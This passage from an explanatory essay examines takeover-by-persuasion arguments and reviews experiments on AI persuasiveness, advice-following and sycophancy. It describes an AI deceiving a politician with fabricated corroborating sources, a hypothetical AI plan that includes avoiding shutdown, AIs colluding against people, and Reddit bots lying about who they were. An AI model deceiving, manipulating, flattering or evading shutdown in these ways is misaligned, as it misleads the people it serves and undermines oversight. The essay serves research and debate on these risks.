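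Another commenter replied that the ability to damage a system is different from the ability to control it usefully. The Stuxnet program reportedly ruined about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but whoever released it could not have used it to run Iran's nuclear programme. A third mocked the exercise with a story set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone more cheaply than any human clerk. This commenter argued that each such story gives the AI a technology that everybody else would also have by then. This argument works well against stories about a single marvellous invention, but less well against the break-in, because widely available defences help only the people who install them.

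### Persuasion and advice

In an online debate about the limits of intelligence, one participant claimed that a superintelligent AI with an internet connection could hold millions of personalised, charismatic telephone conversations at once. A sceptic replied that mass calling no longer works because everybody does it, and that spam filters will have improved by the time such an AI exists. The claim involves both the number of calls and the AI's skill in making them. Computing power determines how many calls the AI can make, but not whether anyone will answer or be convinced. Experiments have begun to test whether AI can convince people.

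An AI could also hide how many online identities it controls. A commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* imagined one that poses as thousands of people, runs a hundred popular blogs, takes freelance work, and invents communities whose members vouch for one another. If it succeeded, the AI might also be running the sources people used to check what it said.

Amodei worries more about a personal AI agent that learns about someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape their opinions. He thinks such an agent would have far more influence than a social network does, and that much more powerful models could probably indoctrinate many people, perhaps most. He offers little direct evidence beyond users' attachments to current chatbots and the delusions some have developed. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the attachments. When OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered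 its users, many of them demanded it back, even though it had not been trying to recruit anyone.

An AI could also gain power by giving good advice, which requires no persuasion in the ordinary sense. In 2014, a commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* suggested that an AI could offer free advice to anyone who asked. The advice would be so good that most people followed it, and they would become richer and more powerful than those who did not. To gain power faster, the AI could advise only people who refused to deal with organisations that ignored its advice.

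This could work even if no doubter ever changed their mind. If firms that follow the AI make up a tenth of an industry and grow 30 per cent a year relative to the others, they will make up half of it in between eight and nine years. The commenter concluded that the AI would effectively control the world, but a firm that follows advice because it is profitable will presumably stop when it no longer is. The AI's power lies in choosing between options that look equally good to the firm, and in departing from the firm's interests in small ways that nobody detects.

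*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, describes how such a departure might go unnoticed. In its scenario, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The next time, the politician listens. Later the AI falsely claims that a trusted adviser is working against the politician. A think-tank report, messages from voters and a remark by the chief of staff all seem to confirm the claim, but they all come directly or indirectly from the AI. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

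The post argues that the politician is behaving sensibly, because an adviser that is nearly always right deserves trust, and colleagues who check everything will fall behind those who don't. Although this AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely and is lying on purpose, the post says it probably could not convince anyone that one plus one is three. A dishonest human adviser could also turn a politician against a colleague, as many have. The AI is more dangerous because it advises thousands of politicians and their staff at the same time.

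### Why people have not done it already

Mowshowitz thinks the modern world is full of weaknesses that people could exploit but mostly do not, so he rejects the argument that somebody would already have seized power over the internet if it were possible. Those who might try usually lack the skill to carry out a complicated plan, cannot get enough others to cooperate reliably, have limited attention, and fear retaliation if they fail. Most people have little to gain and no wish to try. A fast AI with many cooperative copies would have fewer of these problems.

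Mowshowitz suspects, however, that his explanation does not fully account for how little sabotage there is. One of his readers, who agreed that the world is fragile, rightly pointed out that a theory has a serious gap if it predicts much more trouble than actually occurs. Some obstacle that nobody has identified may be stopping people, and it might stop an AI as well.

Mowshowitz wrote this while discussing an informal Twitter poll he ran in 2023 to find out where people disagreed. He asked his followers to assume that an AI loose on the internet was smarter and much faster than any human, could copy itself, and was determined to kill everyone. To make things harder for the AI, he ruled out self-improvement and fundamentally new technology. It had to follow a simple ten-step plan that began with earning money and hiring people, and later included stopping rival AIs, gathering power and avoiding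 a shutdown.

Overall, 34.1 per cent of respondents thought the AI was favoured to succeed and 49.1 per cent thought it was not. Few doubted that it could make money or find people willing to work for it. The most common objection was to the fourth step, stopping rival AIs, which 48.6 per cent thought would probably fail and 43.7 per cent thought would probably work. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the hard part, because rival AIs, if they exist, can fight back and make the contest a fair one.

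He also noticed that respondents could not have treated the steps as independent, since multiplying their answers would have given the AI a much smaller chance. About 30 per cent seemed to doubt nearly every later step, even when told that all the earlier ones had succeeded. Some of them had probably never accepted the premise that the AI was so capable. Mowshowitz warned that his followers were an unusual group and that the poll showed little about the general public. The poll is useful for showing that respondents disagreed much less about bodies and money than about whether other AIs would oppose the AI.

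### An AI that is only slightly better, and AIs with rivals

If AI turns out to be only slightly better than a skilled person, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much weaker, because it relies on inventions and plans that people could not match. The advice route also becomes very slow, since firms that follow the AI and gain only 3 per cent a year on their competitors would need about 74 years to go from a tenth of the industry to half. Karnofsky designed his argument for this case, so it still applies, but only if the AI gets enough computing and its copies cooperate.

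*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, claims that a small advantage in persuasion would also be enough. The AI could help several ambitious people seek power, drop those who failed, and put more effort into those who made progress. It would not have to win over the public itself. The post cites Lenin and Napoleon, who took over countries with only human abilities. It was written in response to a friend who argued that competition for power is already intense and that societies notice strange events and push back. Successful dictators are a poor guide to the odds because, as the post acknowledges, most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many candidates improves the odds, but each needs an attentive helper for years, so the plan again depends on having many copies of the AI.

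The effect of other AIs depends on whether they help or oppose a hostile one. Karnofsky hopes for a world in which law-abiding AIs outnumber dangerous ones, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals today. Speed and numbers would then give a hostile AI no special advantage, because its opponents would have them too. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) likewise considers it possible that many AIs, partly competing and partly cooperating, would settle into a fairly stable balance.

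But a balance among AIs might not protect people. Karnofsky thinks that if most AIs had aims that conflicted with human ones and were willing to cooperate with each other, it would matter little how many companies had built them. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares people in this position to children governing a city of sociopaths. The children might play one faction against another for a while, until the factions realised that they could take the treasure and divide it. The comparison assumes that AIs could make and keep such a bargain more easily with each other than with people, and much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

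Amodei warns that, even without a bargain, a flaw that makes one AI dangerous could appear in others at the same time, because AI companies train their models by similar methods and many products may derive from a handful of models. He adds that where attack is easier than defence, a few hostile AIs could do great harm even if most AIs were on people's side.

Rival AIs should weaken the persuasion arguments most directly, because someone who suspects one AI can ask another. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* accepts that this could help but doubts that it would be reliable. The second AI has to be able to spot the lie and willing to expose it. Even then, the person has two capable advisers who contradict each other, and may believe the one they already trust or dismiss the disagreement as a mistake.

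## Whether AI persuades people better than people do

In studies of text conversations, the best AI systems of 2025 and 2026 changed the opinions of paid participants more than skilled people did, including champion debaters. Most of the change faded within months, and the AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it said more in the time available.

### Earlier experiments

Early comparisons usually found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that propaganda from OpenAI's GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than the original human-written articles, and that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than human writers. In another experiment, GPT-4's messages were at least as persuasive as those of professional political consultants. The survey also reports that in live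 debates where GPT-4 adapted its arguments to its opponent, it was the more persuasive side 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

In the best-known early study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 talk with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, reports that belief fell by 20 per cent and that the reduction persisted two months later. Earlier attempts to weaken such beliefs had achieved much less. But the study included no human persuader, and a patient person with the same facts might have done as well. In 2025 Schoenegger and colleagues compared an AI with online workers who could earn a bonus for being persuasive. The AI was more persuasive, and part of its lead seemed to come from emphatic wording.

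The evidence was still mixed at the end of that year. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and people, but results varied widely between experiments. AI did better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 formal debates between 20 experienced debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The model won 51.2 per cent of them and came sixth out of 21. However, raters judged the debates on the quality of each performance, and a good performance does not always change minds.

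Two large political experiments were published in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. About one American in 25, and one Canadian or Pole in 10, named a different candidate afterwards. The AI had these effects even though participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

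In the other experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. It had more than 42,000 participants, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. A conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

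Neither experiment included human persuaders. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than those of typical video advertisements, but the advertising figures came from other studies with different participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two directly. In August 2025, some Americans watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Others discussed the question with one of four AI models. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 20.3.

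This is a fair test of what a campaign could buy, but not of skill, because the typical AI conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can speak in a minute. Chen and colleagues also planned to compare the AI with a video about the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the screen blank. They instead used an adjusted figure from an earlier study, which put the video's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the AI.

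### AI against skilled persuaders

In the hardest test so far, Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against champion debaters and other experienced persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They registered their designs and main analyses before collecting the data, which prevents them from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

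The AI side used leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. Listeners did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. Both sides argued for the same ten British policy positions, which the debaters had picked as the ones they expected to argue best.

The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders. The first was 132 ordinary online workers. To find the most talented online workers for the second group, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. The third group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth group was 19 professional canvassers, hired at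 £140 an hour, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The four most persuasive people in each of the skilled groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
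| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points either way, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The AI's effect was about 13 points, nearly three times that of an ordinary worker and one and a half times that of an elite debater. Elite debaters beat ordinary workers by 3.6 points, which is less than the AI's lead over the debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, in case the average hid a few very persuasive people. The best of the 275 people had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. The AI also led on all ten topics and in 45 of 49 groups of listeners, defined by traits such as age, politics and personality. Among listeners who had at first opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person. Knowing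 more about the topic protected listeners only slightly. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among those who knew a good deal about it and 7.0 points among those who knew little.

### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to eliminate the AI's lead, first by coaching the people. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read the instructions it had received, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener. They could also look up what the AI would have said in their place at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind.

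Slowing the AI worked much better. The researchers made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to about the length of a debater's, instead of replying at once with nearly 300 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Listeners stayed for as many turns as before, so early departures don't explain the lost lead.

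Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that AI persuades people more because it writes faster, which lets it fit more text, and so more specific factual claims, into the same conversation. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed but only about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was a person or a machine.

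Listeners' ratings fit this account. When the AI had to slow down, listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by almost 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, less than the total number of claims did. Listeners could also detect almost no falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had made things up was nearly unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong. In earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A dishonest AI therefore loses little persuasive power by lying, at least until somebody checks its claims.

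It is still unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each claim. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

They also don't prove that the claims themselves are responsible, because slowing the AI changed the length of its messages and the pauses between them as well as the number of claims. Chen and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. They used the same instruction to persuade with information, and it slightly increased the effect of three of their four models but reduced that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Asking a model for more facts evidently doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. The result with the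 slowed AI is firmer than the explanation, because the researchers assigned listeners to the slow or fast version at random.

If the explanation is right, being faster and being more persuasive are partly the same advantage, and counting both in full would overstate what an AI has over a person. The explanation also supports Barak and Edelman's doubt that great intelligence helps much with persuasion, because the AI was no more persuasive per word than a well-prepared debater.

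There is a limit to how much an AI can gain by making more claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about a sixth of a point per claim. In the 2025 experiments, most conversations contained fewer claims and the estimated gain per claim was nearly twice as large, so additional claims probably bring diminishing returns. Reading time also limits how much an AI can say. Six AI replies of 294 words come to almost 1,800 words, which would take an average reader seven or eight of the conversation's 14 minutes. Even an AI that wrote a hundred times as fast could not fit in much more, so it would have to improve what it says to become far more persuasive in a single conversation.

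The slowed AI's result is only limited reassurance, because it still tied with people who had spent years learning to argue and had then received 16 hours of paid preparation and eight hours of coaching. That makes it about twice as persuasive as an ordinary online worker, so an AI agent at human speed would still be an unusually persuasive internet user. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg suggests that AI companies and regulators could use slower, shorter replies as a safeguard. Such a rule would make chatbots less useful for everything else, and people running downloaded models could ignore it. In the 2025 experiments, the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9 when the researchers added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more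 expensive system.

Those experiments also tested an older fear, that AI will persuade people by exploiting personal information about them. Giving the models a listener's opinions, and in some versions age, gender and politics as well, increased persuasion by 0.4 of a point on average and never by more than one point. This is evidence against cruder claims about targeted propaganda. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's worry about a personal agent that someone has used for years, because a short questionnaire reveals much less about a person than years of conversation.

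Model size was not decisive either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by about twice that much because OpenAI had refined them differently. Persuasiveness may therefore rise or fall from one release to the next without a change in the model's general ability.

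### Donations

Changing an answer on a scale costs a listener nothing, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by donations. Each listener received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The experiment compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what each donation would achieve.

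People who talked with the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) than those who talked with a canvasser, or about 15 pence more per person. Compared with a control conversation on another topic, the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

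Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the difference in pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch's more basic objection is that a result measured in fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. AppcoUK's canvassers raised far larger sums over those seven years, £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, and those donors gave their own money rather than part of a bonus they had just received.

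The test was also poorly suited to canvassers, who mostly talk to people in person. Still, it shows that AI's lead extends beyond the opinions people report.

### How long the effect lasts

The researchers followed up in September 2026, when 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions rated their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Only the AI's remaining effect was distinguishable from zero. It was 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders' (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4).

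The listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. By then the researchers could detect no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. They also could not detect a difference between the two, although the interval was wide enough to include an AI lead of up to five pence. Unlike the original experiments, this follow-up was not preregistered.

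Earlier studies followed up much sooner and found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the American part of the election study about a third did, according to Vanguard. The new figure for AI is about 14 per cent after a median of ten months. The studies differ too much to put these figures on one curve, but together they suggest that most of the fading happens early.

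One conversation with a persuasive AI therefore has little effect by the following year, which supports the view that AI's influence will be modest. A conversation with a skilled person has even less effect by then. But the decay matters much less when persuasion only has to work briefly. Someone who sends money to a fraudster has lost it even if they change their mind ten months later, and a campaign that talks to voters in the last week needs the effect to last only until polling day. Nobody has yet tested the effect of talking with a persuasive AI every day, as someone with an AI adviser could.

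The follow-up does help answer a common suspicion about these experiments, that participants might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted or clicked without thinking. An effect produced that way should not last for months.

### Outside the experiments

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, was paid, and gave a stranger about 15 minutes of attention. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The participants may also have been unusual, since people who would never sign up for paid surveys might be harder or easier to persuade.

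The text format probably favoured the AI, because the debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, the debaters could make several times as many claims, while the AI would have to slow down enough for a listener to follow. If the number of claims explains the AI's lead, most of that lead should disappear over the phone. These results don't support the claim that a superintelligent AI could make millions of irresistible calls. Nobody has run the same contest by voice, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues are less sure that speech would help people, because other researchers have found only small gains from using video instead of text in political messages.

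The rules of the chat held people back too. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the human persuaders could not start writing until the listener had replied. A real campaigner would have a file of prepared answers and, increasingly, an AI to draft replies. A person who sends an AI's messages can make as many claims as the AI does. This weakens the argument that AI agents will out-argue people, but it makes AI more dangerous as a tool, because an ordinary fraudster could buy a subscription and become as persuasive as a champion debater.

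In these experiments, the persuader and listener were always strangers. Much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, and messages from friends can be unusually effective. The experiments therefore don't refute Lee's remark that an AI starts off with no friends, since none of them gave human persuaders the advantage of knowing their listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that they did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

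Linch accepts that AI persuades better than people in the laboratory but doubts that it does as well outside it. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships and capturing attention, and places current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Linch's main reason is that AI persuasion has had few visible effects so far. That is reasonable evidence about AI's present influence but weaker evidence about its ability, because few people may have seriously tried to persuade with it, or successful attempts may be hard to spot.

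Linch also mentions a case that points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users by how often they changed someone's mind. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments of the same kind. The accounts sometimes lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. Experimenters who follow ordinary ethical rules would not let their AI do this, so their results could understate how persuasive an AI can be without those rules. But the forum's users have said in advance that they are willing to change their minds, so they are easier to persuade than most people online.

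No other team appears to have repeated the contests with debaters or canvassers. The closest independent comparison is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for a particular answer. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI 83 per cent of the time and the human 65 per cent. The human advisers were other participants, so the experiment supports the earlier finding that AI persuades better than ordinary people, but it did not compare AI with experts.

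Jones and colleagues also found little sign that true answers were easier to argue for than false ones. Truth helped only when participants were already very confident. This matches the results on political opinions, but here flattery, rather than the number of facts, was most strongly associated with persuasion. The questions had correct answers and the participants wanted to get them right, so they had a reason to listen that people in a political argument often lack.

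## How far one adviser moves a person

In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems argued for positions that researchers had assigned them. Most people who consult a chatbot instead ask it a question and decide how much of the answer to accept. Psychologists have studied this situation with human advisers for decades, and their results provide a baseline for judging how much influence an AI adviser has.

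### Weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. The participant then sees somebody else's estimate and can revise their own, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. Researchers summarise the result as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 40, the adviser says 80, and the participant settles on 52. The participant has moved 12 of the 40 units toward the adviser, so the weight is 12 ÷ 40, or 0.30. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who splits the difference scores 0.5, and someone who adopts the advice fully scores 1. The weight is undefined if the two agree from the start, because the formula would divide by zero, so it cannot measure the influence of an adviser who confirms what people already think,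 as chatbots often do.

A weight of 0.30 is fairly typical. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019) cite an average of about 30 per cent in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. People moved 48 per cent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be good, 37 per cent when the description was neutral, and 32 per cent when it suggested the advice would be poor. Of the characteristics examined, only these hints about quality independently predicted how far people moved.

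Having reason to think an adviser was poor reduced the adviser's influence by only about five percentage points. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may not reduce its influence much either.

People would usually be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. If the true answer in the example was 60, the midpoint between the two estimates would have been exactly right, and in general two people's errors partly cancel out. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call the habit of favouring one's own estimate egocentric discounting. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, suggests that the habit may also be sensible. It accepts that participants would earn more by giving advice more weight, but points out that trusting people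 too readily can have serious consequences outside the laboratory. Ordinary caution looks like a mistake in these experiments because the advisers usually have nothing to gain by lying.

The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. If 100 people have an average weight of 0.37, all of them may have moved 37 per cent of the way towards the advice, or 37 may have adopted it whole while 63 ignored it. If the advice is a dangerous dose of a medicine, everyone takes a somewhat wrong dose in the first case, while 37 people take the full dangerous dose in the second. Real behaviour is a mixture of the two. *Seeking advice*, which cites a 2009 study by Soll and Larrick among others, reports that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analyse past experiments with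 a "dual hurdle" model, which treats rejecting advice and adopting it whole as decisions separate from how far to compromise.

The other-sources argument depends on people moving only part of the way toward each source's view. They do so on average, but some people sometimes adopt a source's view completely. Many decisions are also all-or-nothing, such as whether to resign from a job or hand over a password. For these, researchers count how many people do what the adviser recommends.

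### A pension adviser

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to an AI. They recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions leave the investment decisions to them. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, saw a recommendation they knew came from an AI, and could then revise their choices. A small bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both models worked from the same table of returns and risks.

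The average weight of advice was 0.41, within the range that Bailey and colleagues found for different kinds of adviser. Seventy-seven people did not change their portfolios. Of the 323 who did, 95 per cent moved toward the recommendation, and on average they went about halfway.

People often change a decision when they look at it again, so Choi and colleagues also compared the two randomly assigned groups. The aggressive portfolio had 40 percentage points more in high-risk products than the cautious one, and the people who saw it ended up with 13.7 points more in those products than the other group. Across all eleven products, about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations reappeared in people's final choices (95 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 43).

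Some participants also saw a short explanation of the recommendation. The share that reappeared was 41 per cent with the explanation and 32 per cent without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The advice changed how much risk people took, but Choi and colleagues detected no difference in the return people could expect for that risk.

About 27 per cent of participants believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3 per cent had such a portfolio. Those who were mistaken moved about 14 per cent of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else. Overconfidence may have protected them from the AI's influence. But they were asked about their portfolios afterwards, so they may have decided to ignore the advice and then justified the decision.

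No human adviser took part, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have followed a person more or less closely. Two AI models from the same company gave very different advice from the same data, and participants did not know which one they had. If a company replaced one model with the other, and its users reacted as these participants did, large numbers of savers would take on more risk or less at the same time, even if no one intended it.

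### What people say they followed

Most personal advice has no numerical outcome to measure, so researchers have to ask people whether they followed it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, an experiment led from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

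This figure is the share of people who said they had acted on the advice, which is different from a weight of advice of 0.76. Some of them would presumably have done the same thing anyway. Someone who already meant to start running and heard from a chatbot that exercise helps could truthfully say they had followed its advice. The control group shows how easily people give this answer, because 59.5 per cent of those who had talked about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

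That leaves a difference of 16 percentage points, which is an uncertain measure of influence because the chatbot made more suggestions in the personal conversations, giving people more to follow. Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

People did not seem more careful when more was at stake. Among those who rated their problem as very serious, 62 per cent still reported following the advice, and Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relationship between how consequential the advice was and how often people followed it. They suggest this may be a sign that people misjudge where AI is competent. However, an AI model rated how consequential the advice was. Most participants also brought fairly minor problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about people in a crisis.

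Luettgau and colleagues gave some versions of the chatbot the participant's personal details and answers to earlier questions. This raised the share of participants who said they followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Personal information had a similarly modest effect on political persuasion. The researchers think the effect on advice-following could be larger for a chatbot that remembers hundreds of conversations.

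The advice made little difference to how people felt. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal question reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference at the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who did not, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may simply be more likely to feel better, or to say they do.

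The advice in these results was almost entirely harmless. The researchers used a filter to catch harmful messages before participants saw them, and after reviewing what it caught, they judged only 0.09 per cent of all the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. If three-quarters of people follow sensible suggestions about sleep or job applications, that doesn't mean three-quarters would follow a dangerous one.

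### An adviser that agrees

Maier, Wong and colleagues measured a decision directly in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) and found no sign that the adviser changed it. The experiment had 572 participants, about a quarter of whom acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision by text with either an OpenAI chatbot or another participant, and the rest decided without advice. They all knew that any winner's decision would be carried out with real money.

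People advised by the AI rated their adviser as much more trustworthy and convincing than people advised by a human rated theirs. The differences were about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers. But the differences in average donations were not statistically significant. Donations averaged £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

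The experiment was too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect. Based on the published test results, the chatbot's advice could plausibly have had any effect from lowering the amount people gave by about £10 to raising it by about £1, compared with no advice. But the chatbot clearly had less power over people than their ratings of it might suggest.

This is partly because the AI affirmed what the person was planning in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and never openly challenged a plan. AI researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". When advisers suggested a sum, the averages were similar, at £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for people.

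Maier and colleagues also asked the model how it would divide the money without a participant in the conversation. It gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it talked with participants, its suggestions were much closer to what they were already inclined to do. Testing a chatbot's opinions in isolation may therefore be a poor way to predict what it will advise, and an even poorer way to predict its influence.

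The result also seems to contradict the donation experiment in which an AI raised more money than professional canvassers. The main difference is probably that the AI in that experiment was told to persuade people to give, whereas Maier and colleagues told theirs only to help with the decision and stay on topic. An ordinary chatbot may be able to change people's decisions but rarely do so. This is somewhat reassuring about current chatbots, but much less so about an adviser whose operator has changed its instructions, since the user could not easily tell.

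One weakness of the comparison with people is that 36 per cent of those with a human adviser did not believe the adviser was human. Maier and colleagues got the same result for donations when they counted only those who did.

An adviser that agrees with someone who is wavering may make them certain, an effect that donations and weight of advice do not capture. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, describes experiments in which sycophantic advice affected how people felt about their relationships with others. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people rated an adviser as less manipulative the more it seemed to agree with them. An AI could exploit this to mislead someone by agreeing on small matters first, as a human con artist might, but the experiment did not test this strategy.

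### When there is no right answer

Advice made little difference to judgements about how to divide a lottery prize, but it made a very large difference on another question without an agreed answer. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked Americans whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley if that were the only way to stop it from killing five people. Before answering, participants read a short exchange in which an adviser advised either for or against sacrificing one person to save five.

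All the advice came from ChatGPT in December 2022, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a moral adviser. They also removed the supporting argument from half the answers, leaving only the recommendation. The table gives the percentage of people in each group who judged it right to push the stranger.

| Named source | Supporting argument | Advice was to sacrifice one (%) | Advice was against it (%) |
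|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 |
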